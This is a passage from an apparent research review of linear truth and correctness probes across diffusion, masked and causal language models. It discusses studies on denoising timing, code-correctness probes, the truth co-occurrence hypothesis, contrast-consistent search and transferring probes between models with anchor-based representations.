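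LLaDA's scores also show why cosine similarity is a poor substitute for a probe. Accuracy rose from 86.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14, more than three-quarters of the total gain, and most of this rise came in layers that barely change the direction of the hidden states.

The absolute scores are probably too high, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence than their heights. Each review appears three times with different masks, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention keeping the copies in the same cross-validation fold. If the copies were split across folds, a probe could recognise a review from its training data. This would help probes on Dream and LLaDA most, because their states have several thousand dimensions, compared with 768 in the small models. There is also no untrained baseline, and the words in a review already reveal much of its sentiment, as the 81% at layer 0 suggests.

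### What becomes readable during denoising

A diffusion model generates text over many steps, so researchers can also measure when a property becomes readable. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) hid 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages, had LLaDA restore them in 32 steps, and applied linear probes to the last layer at the originally hidden positions. The table gives the probes' average percent accuracy over three runs.

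| Property of the original word | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Broad category, such as name, number or function word | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Exact word | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Lu describes a coarse-to-fine pattern, but the broad properties hardly become more readable over time. The gain of about two points for parts of speech is smaller than the variation between runs. Because 60% of the words were visible from the start, the context may already have revealed most of what the probes could learn. Starting from a nearly blank passage would test the timing better.

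The low score for exact words is weak evidence about the hidden states. A third of the test words never occurred in the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't name them. It scored 23.4% on the rest. By comparison, in one run, about 62% of the predictions that LLaDA itself made at the first step and never changed were correct. LLaDA's output layer also applies a linear map to the last hidden state, so a linear probe with enough training data should read words far more accurately.

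Zhou and colleagues found clearer differences in timing when models generated whole texts. In the deepest layer they studied in MDLM, topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the denoising steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features occurred in the first eighth of the process. In Dream, topic, sentiment and style features all emerged in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues attribute this delay to Dream's initialization from a causal model's weights. This explanation fits the similarity results, but the models also differed in their number of steps and generation settings.

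Signs of a factual error seem to appear late in other models too. *TRE* (2026) tracks entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, at the tokens revealed in each step. Across several models and datasets, entropy differed between correct and hallucinated answers mainly near the end. *DynHD* (2026) trained a detector on LLaDA's denoising process for trivia questions, and it put most of its weight on the final steps. *HIVE* (2026) builds its detector from the last eight of 32 steps in LLaDA and the last eight of 64 in Dream, but it chose those steps in advance, which doesn't show that they are the best ones.

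Results from these detectors suggest that a probe for false answers should cover the late steps, when most of the answer is visible, although none of the detectors is a simple linear probe on one hidden state. Waiting for those steps gives up some of the early warning that diffusion might otherwise offer.

### Correct and incorrect code

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, come closest to comparing diffusion and autoregressive models on a property related to truth. They tested whether hidden states predict if a program the model has written will pass its tests. For each attempt, they averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens. Their probe direction is the mean of these averages for passing programs minus the mean for failing ones, and they scored each attempt by projecting its average onto that direction. They compared only attempts at the same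 problem, so a probe couldn't score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones.

| Model | Type | Programming tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-flash | Diffusion | Short problems | 0.81 |
| DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder | Diffusion | Short problems | 0.76 and 0.78 (in either order) |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | Diffusion | Short problems | 0.74 |
| UltraLLaDA | Diffusion | Short problems | 0.72 |
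| Stable-DiffCoder | Diffusion | Short problems | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Autoregressive | Based on real software projects | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Autoregressive | Short problems | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Autoregressive | Based on real software projects | 0.56 |

The diffusion models score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Miglani and colleagues warn that the models' training histories, tasks and recording settings differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate an effect of architecture. The same differences keep it from isolating an effect of the objective. According to *Don't Retrain, Align*, Dream-Coder began as an autoregressive model, so the diffusion group includes a model that wasn't trained only with diffusion.

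The scores also depend on which attempts are sampled. DiffuCoder scored 0.84 in a later test on 19 problems, and the change from its earlier score was larger than the gap between some of the models. In the later tests, Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which tends to inflate those scores.

A control experiment is evidence that the probes detect more than style. The researchers made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and some of these changes broke the program. DiffuCoder's probe separated passing from failing versions with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of problems. But on generated programs, each model's confidence did about as well as its probe. The best confidence measure reached 0.838 for DiffuCoder, compared with 0.842 for the probe, and 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 0.677.

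No single layer works well for probing all the diffusion models. DiffuCoder's last layer did almost as well as its best (0.838 against 0.842). On altered programs, however, AUROC fell from 0.80 at the best layer to 0.68 at the last in LLaDA-flash, and from 0.73 to 0.61 in Stable-DiffCoder. Qwen2.5-Coder's probe peaked near the end of the network, later than DiffuCoder's.

Miglani and colleagues point out that a diffusion model can still revise a program when a probe detects an error, while an autoregressive model has already committed to the earlier tokens. But their later DiffuCoder probe read the states at the last denoising step, when little of the program could still change. Pushing the model's states towards the passing direction didn't help, as the model solved 14 of 30 problems with the push and 15 without it. Pushing the states in the opposite direction reduced the number solved to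 5.

### Where the models look up a fact

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced how LLaDA and Dream complete statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of ___". They first hid only the answer, then hid the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") as well, so that the model lost the information it needed. Next, they restored selected hidden states from the first run and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned:

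share restored = (p restored − p hidden) / (p visible − p hidden)

Here "visible" and "hidden" refer to the subject. In LLaDA, restoring the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 recovered 94% of the lost probability. The first attention layer adds information about the relation ("is in the city of") to the subject's position. When Guo and colleagues let the subject attend only to the relation words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained. The feed-forward steps in layers 1 to 8 then appear to retrieve the fact.

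In a causal model, by contrast, the subject's state cannot depend on words that come after it, so a probe at "Tower" can read facts about the tower but not that the sentence is about its location. In LLaDA, a probe at the same position might be able to read which fact is needed to complete the sentence.

The answer reaches the blank only in the late layers. Restoring the state at the blank had almost no effect until about layer 25 of 32, when the effect of restoring the state at the subject began to fall. A researcher who probes only the blank in the middle layers could therefore miss a fact that the model has already retrieved elsewhere. These experiments measure causal effects, so researchers would still need probes to confirm where the fact is linearly readable.

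Dream showed a similar pattern, with an early effect at the subject and a late one at the blank. Guo and colleagues call Dream an "independently trained" model and treat the result as evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to LLaDA. That is reasonable in that Dream shares no weights with LLaDA, but Dream started from Qwen2.5, so it doesn't show what diffusion training produces from scratch. Features common to both models could come from diffusion training or from Qwen's earlier causal training, or they could be common to most Transformers.

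One part of the mechanism is unlikely to come from Qwen, because a causal model can't move information from later words back to the subject. Guo and colleagues tested for this information with questions that name two entities first and ask about them afterwards, such as the director of one film and the composer of another. They used the hidden state at each entity to search four facts about that entity. With states from Dream's first layer, the search found both correct facts for 13.4% of the questions, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. With states from layer 27, it found both for 21.8%.

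Dream therefore seems to have learned to use later words during diffusion training, even though its layers still change hidden states in much the same way as Qwen's. Starting from a causal model can have a lasting effect on one measure and a much smaller effect on another. A researcher building a truth probe may be able to use results from Qwen to decide where to search in Dream, but still has to test the probe on Dream itself.

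## How next-token training can produce a truth direction

In many language models, a linear probe can separate true from false statements along a single direction in the hidden states, called a truth direction. The softmax argument explains why a property that affects the next word tends to be linear, but the truth of a finished sentence often has no effect on the next word. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If so, a model that registers one falsehood can better predict the next. For example, after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, the text is more likely to describe the Earth as flat.

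### Do falsehoods cluster?

To test this on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, of which 2.09% were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

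However, the labels don't show whether an article's claims are false. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the corpus by having annotators judge events from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The stop is labeled certainly false because it didn't happen, even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that negated events cluster, but false claims may cluster more or less strongly.

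The effect is also small. If one mention in an article is certainly false, another has about a 4% chance of being certainly false, up from about 2%. By these figures, knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another by only about 0.0003 bits on average. A long text contains many such clues, but the experiments that follow assume a much stronger link.

### A world of four-token texts

Natural text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency, so Ravfogel and colleagues generated artificial data without these cues. Each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random, as in "France Oslo Italy Lima".

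A model that has memorised the capitals can use the first pair to predict the last token of the second. That token will be "Rome" if "Paris" follows "France", but it could be any attribute if "Oslo" follows "France".

The saving in loss is easy to calculate. Let A be the number of attributes. A model that ignores the first pair does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. A model that uses the first pair has almost no loss on true examples and a loss of log A on false ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log A. As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

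H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The table gives the losses on the last token in bits, for 512 attributes.

| ρ | Ignoring the first pair | Using the first pair | Saving | H(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 4.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.99, the saving is only 0.08 bits, but that is almost half of the remaining loss. Most of the saving comes from the rare false examples. A model that doesn't use the first pair assigns high probability to the correct attribute, so its loss is about 15.6 bits when a different one appears, compared with only 9 bits for a model that has detected that the first pair is false.

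### How a mismatch becomes linearly readable

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a model simple enough to analyse by hand. It has one attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales the result to a fixed length. Each token has its own coordinates in the hidden state, so the trained weights show what each token contributes.

The subject's contribution adds the attribute that the model has stored for it and subtracts the subject itself. The attribute's contribution does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting the attribute. With equal weights, "France Paris" gives

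Paris − France + France − Paris = 0

and "France Oslo" gives

Paris − France + Norway − Oslo

A correct pair cancels, while a false pair leaves four components and therefore a longer vector.

Before normalisation, no linear probe can use this difference, because the state is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. The states for "France Paris" and "Norway Oslo" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France Oslo" and "Norway Paris", so no flat boundary can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other. A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of two bits for the same reason.

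Normalisation removes this obstacle. Suppose the state at the attribute also contains a 1 that marks the token's position and another 1 for the token itself. A false pair leaves four other components, each ½ after averaging over two tokens, while in a true pair these cancel. The squared length is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length makes the position component 1/√2, or 0.71, for every true pair and 1/√3, or 0.58, for every false pair. A probe that reads only this component, with a cutoff of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly, even though the component encodes position and not truth.

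The same normalisation step also improves the next prediction. At the second subject, a true first pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one, so normalisation scales it up more. This makes the logits larger and the model more confident in the attribute it has stored for that subject. After a false pair, the logits are smaller and the prediction is flatter, which is more accurate when the next attribute is random.

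### Memorisation first, truth later

In the main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, including attention and the token vectors, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model memorised the correct attributes. It predicted the second attribute with a probability close to 1, even when the first pair was false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the same time as the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a mismatch with an attribute it hasn't stored.

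As in the simple model, linear probes worked only after normalisation. Along the main axis of variation, each subject's learned vector was roughly the opposite of its attribute's, so averaging a correct pair again cancelled them out.

A higher ρ delayed the truth direction, which still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but never at ρ = 1. This fits the loss calculation, since tracking truth can't lower the loss when every example is true. Yet in the simple model with fixed attention, the direction emerged even at ρ = 1, as a by-product of learning the facts. Attention seems to explain the difference. When every example is true, the first pair doesn't help predict the second, and a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore it. The information needed to check the first pair then never reaches the second subject.

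The best place to probe also varied. With trained attention, the truth of the first pair was much easier to read at the second subject than at the first attribute. In four of five three-layer models, the first layer detected the mismatch at the first attribute, and the second layer copied the signal to the second subject. A probe at the end of a statement could therefore miss a truth signal that the model computes one token later. Even the random initialisation can affect where the signal appears.

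### From the toy task to pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small Transformers with feed-forward layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where someone works. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, then paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. The models again memorised the facts first and developed a truth direction later. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer could separate true sentences from false ones almost perfectly.

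Each of these models learned only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that one direction works across types. The data also contained the co-occurrence by design, so the experiment confirms that the proposed cause is sufficient in a more realistic network but doesn't show whether it operates in ordinary pretraining.

The tests on Llama 3 8B involve ordinary pretraining, but they are less direct. The model completed sentences about the language a person speaks. It gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then subtracted the average hidden state of false sentences from that of true ones and added three times the difference at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the direction affects the model's predictions. The model behaves as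 the hypothesis predicts, but a model that had simply learned to continue patterns in its input would also give more wrong answers after wrong examples.

The study examined timing more closely using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B saved during pretraining. It tested whether the model could complete a fact, how much more uncertain the model was after false statements than after true ones, and whether a probe could detect if the surrounding statements were true.

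| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because the model keeps encountering new facts. The probe scores are also noisy, dropping from 0.84 to 0.78 and recovering within the last 23,000 steps. More importantly, the truth signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation. The incentive to track truth could still be the same, but a deep network seems to compute the truth signal differently.

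*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) also reports that the middle layers of the causal model OLMo became linearly separable on several aspects of trustworthiness soon after pretraining began. Adding a direction from a pretraining checkpoint to a later, tuned version raised its truthfulness score from 0.47 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Pretraining can therefore produce a direction that still influences truthfulness after tuning.

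### The persona explanation

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an older explanation, based on who wrote the text. It suggests that truthful sources share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise this group, or persona, can predict what its members will write about new topics.

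They tested this with artificial arithmetic from several "agents". Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. In one dataset, two agents were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so no group was truthful overall. They trained a small causal model on each dataset and probed its state at the equals sign for whether its answer would be true. The probe did better on operators left out of its own training when the model's training data contained a truthful group. In a related experiment, linear probes could read both the true and the false answer from the same state, which suggests that the model computes both and then selects one.

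The evidence from a full-size model is weaker. In Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, a linear probe applied to a TruthfulQA question, before the model began its answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. This is better than guessing, but the probe could be detecting a false assumption in the question. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to other TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%. Joshi and colleagues note that the correct answer is often "no", which a model could learn without any concept of truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

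The two explanations are compatible, since falsehoods probably cluster partly because one source writes several of them. But only the cancellation mechanism needs a complete statement and a stored fact to compare it with. A persona can be readable from a text's style before the text makes any factual claim, and it can cover facts that the model never learned. Style can't explain the result in the four-token task, because no token there reveals the source. Probing true and false statements about facts that a real model has and hasn't learned would help show which explanation fits it better.

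### Consistent falsehoods

In the four-token task, false attributes are random, so the correct attribute is always the most frequent one for its subject. Real falsehoods, such as popular myths, are often consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained causal models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability that it assigned to the correct solution and all possible errors together. Reproducing the training frequencies would give 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the correct solution had no advantage. With another false rule it was 55.6%, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether the correct solution gets more probability.

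Krestnikov measured the models' predictions and did not probe their hidden states, but a variant of the four-token task shows why the result matters for truth probes. Suppose every subject has one fixed false attribute, so that false texts always pair Italy with Milan. The model still lowers its loss by H(ρ) if it tracks which kind of text it is reading, because it can then predict "Rome" or "Milan" with certainty. But at ρ = 0.5, nothing in the data distinguishes the true set of facts from the false one. A probe trained on labelled examples could still separate true texts from false ones, but its direction would represent which of the two sets the text follows. It might fail on a falsehood outside the fixed false set.

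### What other objectives should do

Ravfogel and colleagues trained only causal models, so the following predictions about masked and denoising models are inferences from the loss calculation. When such a model has to restore "Rome" in "France Paris Italy ___", checking the first pair lowers its loss by H(ρ), as it does for a causal model. Unlike a causal model, it can also use the second pair to restore a word in the first.

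The incentive applies only when the other three tokens are visible. If the first pair is incomplete, the model can't check it, and without "Italy" it has no stored attribute to predict. If each token is hidden with probability t, the other three are all visible with probability (1 − t)³. This is 61% at BERT's masking rate of 15% and 12.5% at 50%. For a diffusion model that draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 25%. Masking should matter less in longer texts, which contain more statements to check. The signal may be strongest at the hidden word, where it improves the prediction, and weaker at the end of the visible statement, where a researcher would normally probe.

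Objectives that replace words with random ones may also reward the same comparison between a stored and an observed attribute. To restore "Paris" in "The capital of France is Rome", a model has to detect that "Rome" doesn't fit, even if no other statement is nearby. The resulting direction might represent out-of-place words more generally, including grammatical errors.

In contrastive learning, whether the encoder learns to represent truth depends on which views are matched. Suppose the two views are the two pairs in a four-token text, which share a truth value but have unrelated subjects. At ρ = 0.5, two true or two false pairs occur together twice as often as chance predicts, while a true and a false pair almost never do. The optimal similarity scores depend on these ratios, so the encoder has to represent truth. If the views are instead two copies of one sentence with different dropout,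 as in SimCSE, they also share a truth value, but the encoder can match them by their words alone and doesn't need to represent truth. Neighbouring passages from real documents fall between these cases, since they may share a truth value but also share a topic and style, which are easier to detect.

No published work seems to have tested these predictions. Detectors for false answers in diffusion models, such as *TRE*, track the model's uncertainty rather than look for a truth direction, so they don't test them either. The nearest evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023). In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they fine-tuned Pythia on statements that linked invented names to famous people. Each statement began with one of two random tags, only one of which marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training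 data. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. The effect also appeared in T5, which was trained by denoising, and in an image classifier.

Models other than causal ones can therefore also learn which sources are reliable. But the effect concerns what a model learns during training, and linear probes may not be able to detect it. In the standard version of the experiment, linear probes could not identify from a question about an invented name which tag had introduced that name.

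Researchers could test the effect of the objective directly by keeping the architecture and data fixed, changing only the objective, and probing every token position for the truth of the first pair. This would take little compute, because a one-layer model of the four-token task trains in at most half an hour on older graphics cards.

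## Truth probes across objectives and model families

Most experiments on truth directions use causal models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) provide a rare comparison of masked, causal and denoising models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for truth directions with a method called contrast-consistent search, and also fitted ordinary linear probes to the same hidden states.

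### One method on six models

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on yes-no questions without using the correct answers. Researchers write two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is correct. They run the model on both and save the last token's hidden state from each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, because otherwise the probe could tell the versions apart by their last word.

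A linear probe turns the two adjusted states into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always returning 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 bring the total down to 0.01.

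A low loss doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth. Tracking any other property that only one version of each pair has, such as being the more common phrase, would also give a low loss. The loss stays about the same if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are masked models, and GPT-J is a causal model with 6 billion parameters. T5 is a denoising model with a two-way encoder and a left-to-right decoder, and UnifiedQA and T0 are fine-tuned versions of it. The table shows average accuracy in percent on ten balanced datasets covering sentiment, topics, natural language inference, story endings and general questions.

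| Model | Training before the test | Model's own answers | Contrast-consistent search | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Masked, then sentence inference | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Masked, then sentence inference | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | Causal | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | Denoising | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | Denoising, then question answering | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
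| T0 | Denoising, then many tasks | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

GPT-J, the causal model, has the lowest supervised score, but its objective may not be the reason. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are both masked models, and the gap between them (6.3 points) is almost as large as the gap between T5 and GPT-J (6.5 points). Further tuning seems to matter about as much, since UnifiedQA and T0 score 5 to 6 points higher than T5. The drop from the supervised probe to contrast-consistent search doesn't depend consistently on the objective either, since it is 17.7 points in RoBERTa, 7.6 in DeBERTa and 16.4 in GPT-J.

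The models also differ in other ways that could affect the scores. GPT-J has many times more parameters than any version of RoBERTa. Burns and colleagues tuned both masked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what the probes have to detect. T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. Burns and colleagues could choose between encoder and decoder states only for the T5 models. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0, mostly choosing whichever gave the lower loss in contrast-consistent search.

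In a further test, Burns and colleagues avoided the tuning problem by using a DeBERTa model that had only masked pretraining. They gave it product reviews, each preceded by a sentence calling the review positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search on the last token's state was 93.7% accurate, about the same as on the tuned DeBERTa. The model's own output scores at that token were 71.6% accurate.

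This result is stronger evidence than an ordinary sentiment score. Whether the label fits the review depends on both together, as in the XOR example, so a linear probe could not have learned it from a state that only added up information about each. Masked pretraining must therefore have led the network to combine the two at a visible token, where the masked loss does little to train this directly. But the result comes from a single dataset, and matching a label to a review is much easier than checking a fact.

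Burns and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search worked better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. They then put questions with absurd answers before each prompt, which lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's states but rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, on the encoder's states. States further from the output were less sensitive to whatever disturbed the answers. Questions with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may come from the unusual format rather than from imitating falsehoods.

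### Scale and topic in causal models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out that directions found by contrast-consistent search often fail on new kinds of statements, especially in causal models. They studied three sizes of the causal model LLaMA 2, using simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four".

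Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find out where to probe. They had the model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Apart from the states at the city name and the very end of the prompt, only those at the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect on the answer. They chose to probe at the full stop because states at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, all the statements that ended in "China" grouped together.

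The truth direction was more general in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe using one direction would get the other kind backwards. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

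Training on statements together with their opposites also helped, because it stops a probe from relying on features that match truth in only one of the two. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, accuracy on Spanish–English translations exceeded 95% in the two larger models with every probing method they used.

True statements are often also likely text, so a probe could succeed by detecting likely endings. In negated statements, however, the likely ending is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA 2 assigns the highest probability of any country to France. Truth and log-probability correlated at 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claim. These probes classified truth well on ordinary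 translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. The truth probes must therefore use something besides plausibility.

### Where truth directions fail

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. A probe for simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers.

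The researchers explain the change by splitting the truth signal into two directions, one that reverses when a statement contains "not" and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and the general one dominated in later layers. Someone who tested only on the training dataset would have had no reason to avoid layer 4.

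Truth was harder to read when checking a statement took several steps. Probes worked well on conjunctions of two facts, but on statements about how many of the listed cities are in a given country, scores began to fall at three cities. On five-city statements, a probe trained on five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city statements reached only 0.57. Two cities don't require real counting, since the model can check each one separately.

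Probes trained on arithmetic showed a similar limit. A probe trained on problems with one operation transferred to simple facts with an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, but probes trained on problems with two operations stayed below 0.65 on problems with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could solve these problems, so low scores on the hardest ones may mean that it never computed the answer, rather than that it represented the truth non-linearly. Problems with more operations also made longer statements, and the added length could itself affect the probe.

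The probe direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the direction for simple facts was almost orthogonal to the one found without a question. Directions for differently worded questions were very similar to one another. The log-odds argument may explain this, since the next token depends on the statement's truth after "Answer:" but usually not after a bare statement.

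### Training on several datasets

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer than Marks and Tegmark did. In *The Confidence Manifold*, they trained probes to tell correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers in 11 causal models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. For eight of the models, the researchers also tested probes on three other question sets, where average AUROCs were only 0.39 to 0.66.

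The TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, using a direction nearly orthogonal to the TruthfulQA one (cosine similarity 0.08). A linear probe can thus separate right from wrong answers in both datasets, but it uses different features in each. Wording may explain much of the 0.99 score, since it alone nearly separated right from wrong answers in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test of HaluEval.

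Differences in the probes' training data may explain the disagreement with Marks and Tegmark. The statements in their datasets follow a few simple templates, while many correct answers in TruthfulQA are denials. A probe trained on TruthfulQA can do well on it by detecting denials and then fail on ordinary questions.

Training on several datasets at once makes such shortcuts less useful. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on another, average AUROCs rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models. In Mistral 7B, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Three GPT-2 models gained no more than 0.05. They were the smallest models in the study and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could explain their smaller gains.

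The advantage of a classifier on the hidden states over the model's own judgement also depended on the dataset. When the researchers asked Qwen2-7B how likely an answer was to be true, its replies reached an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA, where it tended to repeat misconceptions, while the classifier reached 0.93. On the other three datasets, its replies reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the classifier.

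### Moving a probe to another model

Researchers can reuse labelled factual statements to fit a probe to a new model family, because "Paris is in France" is true regardless of the model. They have to collect new labels for a model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer was wrong or deceptive, so reusing an old probe would save the most work in those cases.

A linear probe trained on one model seldom works unchanged on another. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can be run on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this in both directions on multiple-choice trivia. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.48 on the other model, compared with 0.97 on the model they were trained on. Probes can also transfer poorly between models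 from the same family. Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.59 when they applied a probe from the smallest GPT-2 to the next size up, and 0.50 in the other direction.

Because token prediction doesn't fix the coordinates of the hidden states, Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. For trivia, they drew 300 questions from the training data as anchors. A model processes a question, and the researchers join its hidden states from all layers at the end of the prompt into one long vector, g. They do the same for each anchor, which gives a vector a, and calculate the angle

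angle = arccos [ g·a / (|g| |a|) ]

where |g| and |a| are the lengths of the two vectors. Every question thus becomes a list of 300 angles, however wide or deep the model is, and the same position in the list always refers to the same anchor. The researchers train a linear probe on these lists in one model and freeze it. To use it on another model, they run the anchors through that model once, calculate the angles for each new question and apply the probe. They need no labels from the second model.

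A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and a question has the vector (4, 3). Its angles to the anchors are 37° and 53°. A second model represents the same inputs but rotates every vector by 90°, so the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the question becomes (−3, 4). The angles are still 37° and 53°. A probe that reads only the first coordinate returns 4 in the first model and −3 in the second, while a probe on the angles returns the same score in both.

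With anchors, the average AUROC between Llama and Mistral rose from 0.48 to 0.94. Half of these tests involved identifying the option the model was about to choose, and half involved identifying the correct option. For the correct-option tests alone, the averages work out to 0.44 without anchors and 0.89 with them.

The improvement is more than the theory guarantees, because models with identical predictions can still differ in the angles between their states. The success of anchors suggests that these angles are nevertheless similar for many inputs across independently trained causal models.

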